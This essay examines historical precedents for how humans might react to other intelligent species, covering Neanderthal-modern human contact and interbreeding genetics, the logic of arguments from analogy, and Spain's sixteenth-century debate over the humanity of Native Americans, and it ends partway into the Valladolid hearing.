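# How Humans Might React to the Arrival of Many Intelligent Species: What the Precedents Show

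## Has there only ever been one intelligent species?

Humans are the only living species that writes laws, runs courts and universities, and improves its machines from one generation to the next. In roughly 5,000 years of written history, no one has recorded a society meeting another such species, let alone several at once. People still have reason to ask how humans would react, since astronomers search for signals from other planets and some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) describe advanced machines as a new species. With no direct case to study, people argue from partial ones: other human species in prehistory, first contacts between peoples unknown to each other, the treatment of clever animals, false reports of life on the Moon or Mars, and the response to AI so far.

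In *The Second Intelligent Species*, the American writer Marshall Brain wrote that, as far as the evidence goes, the universe contains "exactly one" species that is conscious and intelligent, uses language and mathematics, develops technology and travels in space. The second species of his title is the machine intelligence he expects engineers to build. He grants chimpanzees, dolphins and crows only "glimmers" of such abilities. His test is to give an animal an iPad with directions to Albuquerque, New Mexico, and ask it to drive there. A 16-year-old human can do this, but he thinks no amount of training would enable any other animal to do it.

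Brain's list mixes traits that humans acquired at very different times. Nobody travelled in space before 1961, so if every item were required, humans would not have counted as an intelligent species until then. Whether there has only ever been one intelligent species depends on what counts as a species, what counts as intelligence, and how far back one looks.

### What counts as a species

Biologists use more than twenty definitions of "species", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*. The best known is Ernst Mayr's biological species concept, which says that two populations belong to the same species if they produce fertile offspring when they meet in nature.

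Neanderthals, the extinct humans of Ice Age Europe and western Asia, are the obvious test case. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa 50,000 years ago carry about 2% Neanderthal DNA, so at least some children of mixed parentage must have been fertile. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne thinks this is nearly enough to show that Neanderthals belonged to our species. In *Neanderthals are Homo sapiens, not a different species* (2026), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, he classed them as at most a subspecies. Chris Stringer, who studies human evolution at the Natural History Museum in London, accepts the genetic evidence but thinks interbreeding is a poor test of whether two groups are one species. Different species of bears, baboons and big cats also interbreed, as do at least 16% of bird species by one estimate. Stringer uses anatomy to tell the two species apart. Neanderthals had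 longer, lower skulls and wider pelvises than people today, and the tiny bones of their middle ear differ from ours more, on average, than a chimpanzee's differ from a gorilla's.

David Hillis, a biologist at the University of Texas, agrees with Coyne about Neanderthals, but for a different reason. He thinks of species as lineages that evolve separately, and the Neanderthal and modern human lineages merged. Coyne objects that this definition would immediately make any population stranded on an island a new species. He also concedes that his own test, which is based on interbreeding, does not apply to organisms that reproduce asexually. It therefore can't be used to sort unfamiliar beings that copy themselves into species.

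On the lineage view, an organism is human because of its descent, not its mental traits. A baby who will never reason is still *Homo sapiens*, while a being of different descent would not be, even if it reasoned better than every human. Species and intelligence are therefore separate questions. For studying reactions, it is enough to define a species as a population with its own long line of descent and with bodies that observers can tell apart from those of other populations, whether or not the two can interbreed. Coyne and Stringer can disagree about the Latin name and still agree that early *Homo sapiens* met people built quite differently from themselves, which is what makes the case a precedent.

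### What counts as intelligence

Definitions of intelligence are no more settled. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compared six, based on IQ tests, complex problem solving, reward, adaptation to an environment, efficient learning and prediction. He complained that none is widely accepted and that people keep applying human standards to other things. Chen took his method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that we can judge whether a definition of this kind suits its purpose, but cannot show it to be right or wrong. Zoologists, for example, replaced the everyday word "fish", which had included whales, with a narrower term that was more useful to them.

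This section uses two standards of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) provides the looser one, distilling dozens of definitions into an ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Animals can have this ability to varying degrees. The stricter standard requires language, cumulative technology (tools and techniques that each generation inherits and improves) and institutions (shared rules that outlast the people who made them). A species that meets the stricter standard can bargain, make promises, side with one group of humans against another, and remember a wrong for a century. A crow may be very clever and do none of this, so people would probably react to it differently.

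The strict standard needs careful handling, because Europeans once used something like it against other humans. A working group of Indigenous studies scholars wrote in The Conversation that Columbus and later explorers judged the peoples of the Americas less advanced because they lacked writing, a judgement that led to decades of servitude. The standard therefore cannot require writing, since kinship rules, councils and trading customs kept in memory are institutions as much as a written constitution is.

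### Three readings of the claim

By the strict standard, humans have been the only intelligent species throughout written history. No other species has had language, cumulative technology and institutions in the last 5,000 years. But that period covers less than 2% of the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed, and the last Neanderthals died some 35,000 years before writing began.

The claim is false or at best doubtful over the whole existence of *Homo sapiens*, about 300,000 years. Neanderthals lived through nearly nine tenths of that time, and Stringer counts at least four human species within the last 100,000 years. It is harder to know whether any of the others met the strict standard. In Pioneer Works' *Close Encounters in the Fourth Dimension*, the archaeologist Rebecca Wragg Sykes reports very good anatomical evidence that Neanderthals could make sounds much like ours and that their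 hearing was tuned to the frequencies of speech. She considers it unknowable what they talked about. They made stone tools, used mineral pigments and built large rings of broken stalagmites deep inside a cave at Bruniquel in France.

Institutions leave little trace among people who do not write. If that counted against the Neanderthals, it would also disqualify our own ancestors. The anthropologist Kathryn Denning (2006), in *Ten Thousand Revolutions*, pointed out that ten thousand years ago nobody on Earth was living what people now call a civilised life. A test that requires cities and law codes therefore excludes Neanderthals and every *Homo sapiens* who ever met one. Under Coyne's classification, it would be true only in name that there has only ever been one intelligent species, because that species would once have had far more physical variety than it does now.

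By the looser standard, which requires only achieving goals in more than one kind of environment, humans have never been the only intelligent species. Apes, whales and crows all meet it, and they have shared the planet with humans from the start. Brain's test of driving to Albuquerque measures success in surroundings that humans built for themselves. A teenager would do no better at living on squid in the Pacific than a dolphin would at driving the car.

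A few researchers have asked whether an industrial species could have lived on Earth many millions of years before humans. The evidence did not convince Wragg Sykes, but she notes that such a species would leave little behind. After tens of millions of years, everything that humans and their extinct relatives have made will amount, on average, to a layer of rock thinner than a hand's breadth, so the absence of ruins is weaker evidence against an earlier industrial species than it looks.

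### How an argument from precedent works

An argument by analogy carries a feature over from a case people know (the source) to one they do not (the target). Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding among different things, whether or not the things look alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out the argument as philosophers write it, with two premises and a conclusion: the source resembles the target in certain known respects; the source has some further feature; therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion can be false even when both premises are true.

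In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets resemble Earth in orbiting the sun, turning on an axis and, in several cases, having moons, and he concluded that they might well have inhabitants. The similarities were real, but moons and rotation do little to explain why Earth has life. The philosopher Paul Bartha argues that a good analogy needs more than a number of similarities. In the case we know, something must clearly connect the similarities to the further feature, and the case we are inferring about must have no critical difference that would break that connection.

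When the physicist Stephen Hawking warned against alerting extraterrestrials to our existence, he pointed to Columbus. A writer in The Space Review recounts that Columbus's voyages began a series of contacts in which native populations fell by up to 90%. Old World diseases, carried by the people who arrived, caused many of those deaths. A radio signal from a distant star can't carry disease, so this part of the comparison fails for a signal, even if other parts hold. It might still hold for a landing if germs from another planet could live in people, which is far from certain.

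Counting historical cases does not give a reliable probability of how humans would react. John Stuart Mill thought something similar was possible with analogies, so that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, there is a nine-in-ten chance that they agree in the next. But nobody knows how to count properties, and whoever makes the comparison also picks them, so an advocate chooses similarities and a critic chooses differences. Historical cases have the same problems. The European conquest of the Americas could count as one case or as several hundred, one for each people. Many of the best-documented contacts also share a single cause, European expansion, so they are not independent.

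Even a random sample of six from all possible contacts would leave wide uncertainty. If five of the six ended in disaster, the standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate of disaster would run from about 36% to 99.6%. When an event is unprecedented, forecasters have no past frequency to start from. They do better with wars, famines and pandemics because these recur, as a contributor to the forecasting site Metaculus explains.

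A handful of cases can still be useful. They show what people are capable of doing, and a single counterexample disproves a claim about what people always do. The historian of science Steven Dick (2018), in *History*, recounts that when the astronomer Percival Lowell announced in the 1890s that Martians had dug canals, the public was fascinated but did not panic. News of intelligent aliens therefore does not cause panic by itself. Dick calls analogy "far from predictive" but a source of useful guidelines, and the psychologist Albert Harrison (2015), in *Encountering extraterrestrial intelligence*, treats past events as approximations that fit some contact scenarios better than others. Denning had earlier asked, in *The History of Contact on Earth* (2010), whether past contacts supply data about human behaviour or only rhetorical emphasis. The best available answer is to compare many cases,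 because a pattern that recurs in episodes with little else in common is more trustworthy than any single story, however vivid.

### Host, newcomer or stronger party

People who use these precedents disagree about which part humans would play. NASA began its first search for extraterrestrial signals on 12 October 1992, five hundred years after Columbus's landfall. The historian Rebecca Charbonneau quotes a scientist who compared listening for signals to sailing the high seas without knowing what peoples lay ahead. That comparison makes humans the explorers, whereas Hawking used Columbus's voyage to compare humans to the people Columbus encountered.

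The group already living in a place is the host, and the group that arrives is the newcomer. Humans have been both. *Homo sapiens* were newcomers when they first entered Neanderthal territory more than 200,000 years ago. A third role, the stronger party deciding what to do about a weaker one, doesn't depend on anyone arriving. Brain's example is the chimpanzee, which people keep in zoos or leave in nature preserves and would not consider licensing to drive.

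These positions would probably produce different behaviour. Hosts must guess a stranger's intentions quickly and with a great deal at stake, so fear, curiosity and offers of alliance are all likely, perhaps from rival factions at the same time. Newcomers who want land or labour have a motive to decide that the people living there have no claim to either. A secure stronger party is under no such pressure and can go centuries without deciding what it owes the weaker side, because delay does it no harm. The roles also overlap and change. The Spaniards who landed in Mexico in 1519 were newcomers, outnumbered and dependent on local allies, and two years later their side held the capital. How people treat chimpanzees is therefore poor evidence of how they would behave as frightened hosts, though it may be good evidence of how they would treat a new kind of mind that they owned.

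### Five questions for comparing cases

Episodes as unlike as a conquest and a radio scare are comparable only if one asks the same things of each.

1. Who arrived? The answer separates hosts from newcomers. Sometimes nobody arrived: apes were there all along, and a signal can come without its sender.
2. Who held power? Weapons matter, but so do numbers, control of food and knowledge of the country, and the balance can shift partway through.
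3. How did each side classify the other, and on what evidence? People have judged strangers by their bodies, speech, tools and religion, and often by hearsay. Surviving accounts usually come from one side only, so the other side's view may need reconstructing.
4. Who gained from that classification? A man who stands to acquire land or labourers if his neighbours turn out to be less than human is a poor witness on the point. Someone who reaches a conclusion against his own interest is a better one.
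5. How did it end, and how fast? When a radio play about a Martian invasion frightened some American listeners in 1938, the alarm lasted an evening. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* went on meeting, and having children together, for something like 160,000 years.

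## When several human species lived at the same time

At least four other kinds of human, including Neanderthals, shared the Earth with *Homo sapiens*, or modern humans, in the last Ice Age. All were hominins, members of the human branch of the family tree after it split from the chimpanzee branch. The table lists the species that probably lived at some point between 100,000 and 40,000 years ago.

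| Species | Where | Dates of known remains |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | Africa, at times southwestern Asia, and by 45,000 years ago Europe, Siberia and Australia | About 300,000 years ago to the present |
| Neanderthals | Europe and western Asia, east to the Altai mountains of Siberia | About 430,000 to 40,000 years ago |
| Denisovans | Siberia, the Tibetan Plateau and other parts of eastern Asia | About 200,000 to 50,000 years ago, possibly later |
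| *Homo floresiensis* | The island of Flores, Indonesia | Bones from about 100,000 to 60,000 years ago, tools until about 50,000 |
| *Homo luzonensis* | The island of Luzon, Philippines | At least 50,000 years ago, perhaps more than 130,000 |

The youngest find from a species rarely comes from its last members, so any of the extinct species may have survived for some time after its latest known date. The two island species are the least known. *Homo floresiensis* stood a little over a metre tall and had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's. *Homo luzonensis* is known only from a handful of teeth and small bones from one cave. Modern humans must have passed through the region on their way to Australia, but nobody has found evidence that they met either species, and geneticists have found no sign of either in the DNA of people living there now.

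People in New Guinea and on nearby islands owe a few per cent of their ancestry to Denisovans. A bone from Denisova Cave in Siberia, which gave the Denisovans their name, belonged to a girl with a Neanderthal mother and a Denisovan father. At least three of the five species therefore had children with one another. Geneticists call such interbreeding admixture when it leaves one population's DNA in the descendants of another.

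Most of what we know about relations between human species concerns Neanderthals and modern humans. Modern humans moved into Neanderthal territory more than once. Guran, Yousefi and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructing contact and a potential interbreeding geographical zone*, list modern human remains in the eastern Mediterranean from about 194,000 to 177,000 years ago and again from 120,000 to 90,000, with permanent settlement only from about 55,000. They used the climate and terrain around 38 Neanderthal and 45 modern human sites from the middle of that span to map where else each species could have lived. The two ranges overlapped in the Zagros Mountains, mostly in today's Iran. That makes the Zagros a sensible place to dig, but overlapping habitat doesn't prove that the two species met there.

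### How Neanderthals lived

Neanderthals hunted large animals and fixed stone points to wooden shafts with tar they cooked from birch bark. At Üçağızlı II, a cave on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, Neanderthals and modern humans left similar tools, bones of the same prey, and the same types of seashell, pierced and strung as ornaments, according to Live Science's *Neanderthal DNA still survives in our human family tree*. The two groups may have lived there thousands of years apart, so it is unclear whether either learned from the other.

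Some Neanderthals cared for people who could not look after themselves. Excavators found the remains of ten Neanderthals at Shanidar Cave in Iraqi Kurdistan. One was a man of about forty who had lost the use of his right arm, and probably the sight of one eye, years before he died. He probably needed help to live that long.

Neanderthal groups with very similar DNA could evidently have quite different customs for their dead. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two Belgian caves. At Spy the bones lay in their anatomical order, which suggests burial, although some archaeologists doubt it. At Goyet somebody had broken up the bodies, apparently to eat them, and an earlier study, *Neandertal cannibalism and Neandertal bones used as tools in Northern Europe*, reports that bones were also used as tools.

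### Dating the mixture

Geneticists date interbreeding by the length of the DNA stretches it left in a genome. The child of a Neanderthal and a modern human inherits whole Neanderthal chromosomes. In each later generation, chromosomes swap segments, which cuts the Neanderthal stretches shorter. A centimorgan is a length of DNA with about a 1% chance of being cut in each generation, so after *t* generations the stretches average roughly 100/*t* centimorgans. That is 20 centimorgans after five generations and 1.25 after eighty.

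Sümer, Rougier and colleagues applied this method to some of the oldest modern human DNA from Europe in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (2024). The DNA came from six people who lived about 45,000 years ago, whose bones were found in a cave at Ranis in Germany, and from a skull found 230 kilometres away at Zlatý kůň in Czechia. Two of the six were a mother and her small daughter. The Zlatý kůň individual was about as closely related to two of the Ranis people as a second cousin.

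About 2.9% of the DNA in the two best-preserved genomes was Neanderthal. The lengths of the Neanderthal stretches indicate that the mixing happened 56 to 98 generations before these two people lived, or roughly 1,600 to 2,800 years at 29 years a generation. Radiocarbon dates one of them, a man or boy from Ranis, to between 43,400 and 46,580 years ago, so the mixing happened 45,000 to 49,000 years ago.

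The date applies to far more people than the six at Ranis. In the Ranis genomes, stretches of Neanderthal DNA tend to be in the same places, and to end at the same points, as in people living outside Africa today. Sümer and colleagues conclude that both groups got their Neanderthal DNA from one episode of admixture, when the ancestors of all non-Africans sequenced so far were still a single population. The Denisovan admixture must be more recent, because every population with Denisovan DNA also carries Neanderthal DNA from this episode.

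In a second study published the same day, Iasi and colleagues estimated that the episode of interbreeding with Neanderthals happened about 47,000 years ago and lasted about 7,000 years, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Unraveling Human History* (2024). They compared 59 ancient and 275 present-day genomes, according to a summary from CARTA, a centre for research on human origins. The duration is less certain than the date, because a short episode and a long one with the same average age leave stretches of Neanderthal DNA of similar length. *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal Introgression Dating* is about this problem.

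The two species could have met only rarely and still left living people with 2% Neanderthal DNA. Neves and Serva (2012), in *Extremely Rare Interbreeding Events Can Explain Neanderthal DNA in Living Humans*, modelled two populations of equal fitness that lived in one region and occasionally exchanged members. The model best matched the amount of Neanderthal DNA in living people when the populations swapped a single pair of individuals every 77 generations, or about once in two thousand years. A short period of frequent mixing could also have produced the 2%, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which happened.

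Sümer and colleagues estimate that the Ranis population had an effective size of about 300, with a range of 242 to 374. This figure, inferred from how inbred the genomes are, measures breeding individuals, so the number of people alive at one time, including children and the old, was probably larger. The team found no trace of this population in later people. Another team had reported a trace in two individuals from Crimea, but Sümer and colleagues could not reproduce that result. The early modern humans sampled at Ust'-Ishim in Siberia and Oase in Romania seem to have left no descendants either. Small groups of *Homo sapiens* in Ice Age Europe were thus not assured of survival, and only some of the newcomers went on to replace the Neanderthals.

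Archaeologists have also struggled to tell which species made which tools in this period. The stone industry at Ranis is one of several they could not confidently assign to a species until they had DNA from bones in the same layers. If specialists cannot reliably tell the makers apart by their tools, the newcomers probably lacked the kind of technical lead that Europeans later had over many of the peoples they conquered.

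### Why the mixture looks one-sided

Neanderthal DNA has been found in every early modern human from Eurasia, but no late Neanderthal has yet been found with recent modern human DNA. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues looked for it in ten Neanderthal genomes from Belgium and France. Their abstract mentions 27 Neanderthals from ten sites, but these are 27 sets of remains, which came from at least 11 individuals according to Nature Asia's *The genetic diversity of the last northwestern Neanderthals* (2026).

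These Neanderthals lived at most 500 generations after the two species could first have met in this period. After 500 generations, stretches of modern human DNA would average only 0.2 centimorgans, but a genome with modern human ancestry from this period would contain many of them, and several should still exceed 1 centimorgan. The longest that Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found was 0.41 centimorgans. Four of the ten genomes had possible short stretches, which are consistent with much older interbreeding or with inheritance from the common ancestors of both species.

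Five hundred generations is an upper limit for the overlap. In northwestern Europe it began about 47,000 years ago, some 7,000 years, or 240 generations, before the Neanderthals disappeared. Radiocarbon dates on bone tools suggest there may have been no overlap at all in Belgium.

Geneticists now have nuclear DNA (the main part of the genome, inherited from both parents) from 16 Neanderthals less than 50,000 years old, and none has a recent modern human ancestor. They also have DNA from 13 modern humans who lived in Eurasia before 40,000 years ago. All 13 have Neanderthal ancestry, and four had a Neanderthal ancestor four to ten generations back. Bossoms calls this a "striking asymmetry" in the Institute of Natural Sciences' *No signs of genetic poverty among the last Neandertals of North-Western Europe* (2026). If four in 13 Neanderthals had also had recent mixed ancestry, a random sample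 of 16 would include none of them about 0.3% of the time. But the samples are not random. The four modern humans come from two sites, one in Romania and one in Bulgaria, and many of the Neanderthals come from a cluster of Belgian caves.

Population size and geography may explain why Neanderthal DNA spread more widely among modern humans than modern human DNA did among Neanderthals. Modern humans picked up Neanderthal DNA early, while the ancestors of later Eurasians were still one small population, so all their descendants inherited some wherever they went. Neanderthals were already spread over a continent and a half, so a modern human who had children with Neanderthals in the Balkans would have affected the ancestry of people there but of hardly anyone in Belgium. The Neanderthal DNA in living people is also slightly closer to the DNA of a Neanderthal from Vindija, Croatia, than to that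 of the woman from Goyet, Belgium, whose genome was sequenced in full, which hints that the mixing happened elsewhere.

Bossoms Mesa and colleagues list other possibilities: unequal numbers, partner preferences, mixed children growing up mainly among modern humans, or their faring worse in one population than in the other. Each would leave much the same gap in the Neanderthal record.

The X chromosome provides evidence about which men and women had children together. Women have two X chromosomes and men have one, so if most couples consist of a man from group A and a woman from group B, their children receive fewer X chromosomes from A than they would if the reverse pairing were equally common. Living people have almost no Neanderthal DNA on the X. In *Interbreeding between Neanderthals and modern humans was strongly sex biased*, Platt, Harris and Tishkoff (2026) examined DNA that passed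 from modern humans to Neanderthals and found 62% more modern human ancestry on Neanderthal X chromosomes than on the other chromosomes. They infer that the couples were mostly Neanderthal men and modern human women.

Natural selection was the main rival explanation. If Neanderthal and modern human genes on the X chromosome had worked badly together, selection should have removed the foreign genes from both species, yet Neanderthals had an excess of modern human genes there. If Neanderthal X chromosomes had carried too many harmful mutations, the modern human replacements should have been concentrated in the working parts of the chromosome, but Platt and Tishkoff (2026) point out in *Cultural and social drivers of human genetic variation* that they were scarcer in those parts.

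This modern human DNA had entered the Neanderthal population about 250,000 years ago, during a much earlier contact. *A modern human range expansion ~300,000 years ago explains Neandertal origins* cites estimates that such early mixing supplied about 5% of Neanderthal ancestry. The bias plausibly persisted until the last contact, 200,000 years later, since that would explain the missing Neanderthal DNA on our own X chromosomes, but this is still an inference. In the earlier contact, children of modern human mothers must have grown up and had families among Neanderthals, or their DNA would not be there. A preference for certain couples therefore cannot by itself explain why no such children appear among the last Neanderthals, because where the children lived also matters.

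### Explanations of the disappearance

Researchers have proposed dozens of causes for the Neanderthals' disappearance. In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) sort them into four groups and note that several could be true at once.

Demographic explanations for extinction start with small populations. In a scattered population of a few thousand, people struggle to find partners, relatives have children together, and a chance run of few births or many deaths can wipe out a band. In some models, these problems or a small drop in women's fertility are enough to cause extinction. In another, modern humans have no advantage but replace the other species by chance, because they keep arriving from a larger population.

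Neanderthals may have died out because of environmental causes, such as the period's violent climate swings, a large volcanic eruption in Italy, or diseases that modern humans brought with them. Modern humans may instead have outcompeted them for food and land by hunting better, eating a wider range of foods or having larger social networks. Or Neanderthals may have been absorbed, having so many children with the newcomers that they stopped being a separate people.

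Two studies from 2026 on the first two groups seem at first to disagree. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, March 2026) describes a population with very little genetic variety. It uses mitochondrial DNA, a small, separate part of the genome that children inherit only from their mothers, and adds ten new sequences to 49 published ones. Of the 22 late Neanderthals with usable sequences, 20 belonged to one maternal lineage, which stretched from Spain to the Caucasus. That lineage began to branch about 65,000 years ago, near the end of a very cold period, when archaeological sites were concentrated in southwestern France. The survivors apparently spread out from there, and their maternal lineage replaced almost all the others. Then, between about 44,500 and 42,000 years ago, the effective population fell sharply.

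In June, Bossoms Mesa and colleagues reported no sign of genetic decline. The Goyet woman, who lived about 45,000 years ago, had no unusually long stretches of DNA that were identical on both copies of her chromosomes, so her parents were not close relatives. Three measures of harmful mutations showed no significant rise from earlier to later Neanderthals. With so few genomes, the tests could have missed a modest rise, and two of the three came fairly close to the usual threshold for significance. Still, the results do not resemble the steady deterioration that biologists have measured in some dying species. *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) quotes Benjamin Peter, one of the geneticists, as saying that this population "does not seem to be dying out".

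The findings are compatible because they concern different things. Fotiadou and colleagues describe the low maternal genetic diversity of late Neanderthals, whereas the June result is about whether their genomes were getting worse. A population can have low diversity for 20,000 years without any further decline. The Goyet woman had about 1.5 differences between her two sets of chromosomes for every 10,000 positions, compared with 7 or 8 in the Ranis people, so Neanderthal diversity was clearly low.

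A late crash in numbers would also barely change this measure. A population with *N* breeding members loses about 1/(2*N*) of its variation per generation. With 1,000 breeding members, a decline lasting 2,500 years, or about 86 generations, would remove about 4%. The Goyet woman also lived at about the time the decline began, too early for her genome to reflect most of it. Slow genetic decay now looks unlikely to be the main cause, but a rapid fall in numbers remains plausible. The Institute of Natural Sciences says the June results do not rule out demographic weakness.

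The March study makes it harder to explain the Neanderthals' extinction by climate alone. They had already survived one severe population contraction and spread across Europe again. They did not recover from the second, and the obvious difference is that modern humans were by then living on the same continent. Competition could explain this, but so could disease, or simply the Neanderthals' smaller numbers. There is no direct evidence of fighting between the two species that would settle the question.

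Inbreeding also does not explain very well why modern humans survived and Neanderthals did not. Sümer and colleagues measured the share of each genome in long stretches where both copies match, a sign that a person's ancestors were related. It was 5.2% and 7.2% in the two best-preserved modern humans and 7.0% in the Vindija Neanderthal. Both kinds of human were living in small groups, but modern humans may have survived because more of them kept arriving.

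### Could the newcomers have absorbed them?

Absorption is the most peaceful of the four explanations and the easiest to test. If immigrants replace a share *m* of a population in each generation, and everyone chooses partners without regard to ancestry, (1 − *m*)^*t* of the original ancestry is left after *t* generations. With *m* at 0.5%, or one newcomer in every 200 people, the original share falls as follows.

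| Generations | Years, at 29 per generation | Original ancestry left |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,450 | 78% |
| 240 | 7,000 | 30% |
| 500 | 14,500 | 8% |
| 1,060 | 31,000 | 0.5% |

No one in this example fights, starves or has fewer children than anyone else. A small number of immigrants is enough to make a people disappear as a distinct group, provided that they never stop arriving and no one migrates the other way.

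Amadei and colleagues derive the same formula in more steps. They model many small Neanderthal tribes of constant size that receive modern humans from a practically unlimited supply. Immigrants arrive in cycles 50, 100 or 150 years apart, and their genes are neither better nor worse than the Neanderthals'. The team considers replacement nearly complete when 99% of people have two modern human copies of a given genetic marker, which corresponds to the last row of the table. For this to happen in 10,000 to 30,000 years, immigrants must make up between 0.8% and 8% of a tribe in each cycle. In the simplified version, reaching that point within 500 generations would take a little over 1% per generation, twice the rate in the table. The team regards these small numbers as conservative, because any disadvantage in the Neanderthal genes would have sped up the replacement.

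The model shows that absorption could have happened, but it also predicts that the last Neanderthals were heavily mixed. At 0.5% per generation, someone born 50 generations after the start would have 22% modern human ancestry, rising to 70% after 240 generations. But in the ten genomes from Belgium and France, recent modern human ancestry is indistinguishable from zero.

Amadei and colleagues knew of earlier unmixed specimens and admitted that these seem to conflict with the model. They suggested that such people came from rare, isolated communities, and that most other Neanderthals had by then become so mixed that nobody would label them Neanderthals. This was a reasonable defence in November 2025, but the June genomes have weakened it considerably. Even if half of all late Neanderthals had lived in unmixed communities, the chance that 16 randomly sampled individuals would all come from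 those communities would be about one in 65,000. The true odds are less extreme because the samples come in clusters, but the Belgian and French Neanderthals were part of a well-connected regional population and do not look like an isolated remnant.

Early modern human remains don't show a mixed majority either. If Neanderthal tribes had gradually turned into modern human ones, some skeletons from the period should have about half Neanderthal ancestry. The highest share known in an early modern human is 6% to 9%, in the man from Oase. A half-Neanderthal population might still be found in southwestern Asia or the Balkans, where ancient DNA is scarcer. In northwestern Europe, absorption can explain at most a small part of what happened to the Neanderthals.

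Modern humans largely replaced Neanderthals and Denisovans, with a little interbreeding. Geneticists had reached that view soon after the first Neanderthal and Denisovan genomes in 2010, and *Ancient DNA and the rewriting of human history* calls it "leaky replacement". Interbreeding gave modern humans some useful gene variants for immunity and skin, but it did not preserve the Neanderthals as a people.

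### What each side thought of the other

Researchers can learn from bones and DNA who survived and who had children with whom, but almost nothing about what Neanderthals and modern humans thought of each other. Only two of the five questions for comparing cases have good answers here: modern humans were the ones who arrived, and the Neanderthals were gone by the end of the contact. Answers about who held power are partly guesswork based on population sizes. How each side classified the other, and who gained from it, are unknown.

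Live Science notes that no archaeological site shows Neanderthals and modern humans living together. Genomes can't be used to tell whether a couple met through trade, an alliance or a raid. Platt, Harris and Tishkoff consider "mate preference" a simpler explanation of the sex bias than different patterns of migration by men and women, but the term describes only who had children with whom. That pattern could result from a preference of Neanderthal men, a preference of modern human women, or the regular capture of women. Platt told Killgrove, in *Humans and Neanderthals interbred*, that the social side is something "we're a long way from knowing".

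Even dramatic evidence, such as the remains at Goyet, settles little about how human species treated one another. The people eaten there were women, adolescents and children who were not closely related, and the chemistry of their bones suggests that they came from outside the area. They look like victims of violence against strangers, but their killers were probably Neanderthals like them.

The man from Oase is better evidence of how the two species behaved towards each other. He had a Neanderthal ancestor a few generations back. Somebody fed and protected that ancestor's child, who grew up and had children, and whose descendants ended up among modern humans. So at least one group accepted a half-Neanderthal child, or at least kept it alive. Nobody knows whether they thought of the child as different.

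## Spain's debate over whether Native Americans were fully human

Spanish friars, officials and settlers wrote thousands of pages about what they thought of the people they met in the Americas. We have no such written evidence from the Ice Age. The Spaniards were newcomers but soon became the stronger party in most places where they settled. For more than half a century after Columbus's first voyage, they argued about what they could lawfully do to people Europeans hadn't known existed.

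Much of the argument was about labour. Under a system called the *encomienda*, the Crown gave a colonist the right to tribute or work from a group of Native people. In return, the colonist only had to provide a priest to convert them, a duty he sometimes ignored, according to Salem Press' *In Defense of the Indians*.

### From a sermon to the New Laws

In December 1511 the Dominican friar Antonio de Montesinos told the settlers of Santo Domingo that they were living in mortal sin because of their cruelty to the Native people. He asked whether these people were not men with rational souls. His words survive only in a history that another friar, Bartolomé de las Casas, wrote decades later. The settlers complained to King Ferdinand, who was angry with the Dominicans but also convened a committee. Its work led to the Laws of Burgos of 1512, which set rules for food, rest and religious teaching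 but left the encomienda in place.

A royal jurist then wrote the *Requerimiento* (1513), a statement for Spanish commanders to read aloud before they attacked. It begins by saying that God created one man and one woman, the ancestors of both speaker and listener. It then says that the pope has given these lands to the Spanish Crown, so the listeners must accept the Church and the Crown as their superiors. If they refuse, the Spaniards will make war on them and enslave them, and the deaths will be the listeners' own fault. Commanders often read this in Spanish to people who did not know the language. Formally, the Crown was treating its listeners as rational people who could accept or refuse an offer, and it used their refusal to justify enslaving them.

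By the 1530s, priests in the colonies were protesting to Pope Paul III about unjust wars and slavery. They reported that some colonists excused both by calling Native people subhuman, according to Empire and American Religion's *Sublimis Deus* (2026). The pope replied in 1537 with a bull, or formal papal decree, also titled *Sublimis Deus*. In it he called Native Americans "true men", forbade anyone to enslave them or take their property, and ordered missionaries to convert them by preaching and good example. He extended the order to all peoples whom Christians might discover later, as quoted in the National Library of Medicine's *AD 1537*.

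The pope soon gave up the means of enforcing the bull, which had stated that Native Americans were human. A companion letter threatened enslavers with excommunication, but Charles V, Ferdinand's grandson and successor, resented the interference, and the pope annulled the letter in 1538. Doctrine of Discovery, a website about the papal grants of American land, considers that the annulment effectively nullified the bull as well. Empire and American Religion finds it unclear whether the pope ever formally revoked the bull.

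Charles V went further in the New Laws of 1542, which prohibited any new enslavement of Native people and ordered that encomiendas return to the Crown when their holders died. Settlers in Peru rebelled under Gonzalo Pizarro, whose brother had conquered the Incas, and in 1546 they killed the viceroy who had come to enforce the laws. Officials in Mexico avoided a similar revolt by not applying the laws. Charles had already given way in 1545 by letting heirs inherit encomiendas again, since most of the settlers' income depended on them, but he kept the ban on new enslavement.

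### The hearing at Valladolid

In April 1550 Charles halted new conquests until a panel could advise him whether such wars were just. According to History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People*, more than a dozen theologians, officials and administrators met in the Spanish city of Valladolid to hear Las Casas and Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda. Las Casas, by then a bishop, had spent much of his life in the Americas. Sepúlveda, a scholar who had translated Aristotle's *Politics*, had never been there.

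The Crown and the pope had already accepted that Native Americans were human, so the panel did not have to decide that. The speakers agreed that the aim was to convert them, but disagreed about whether Spain could conquer them first and preach to them afterwards.

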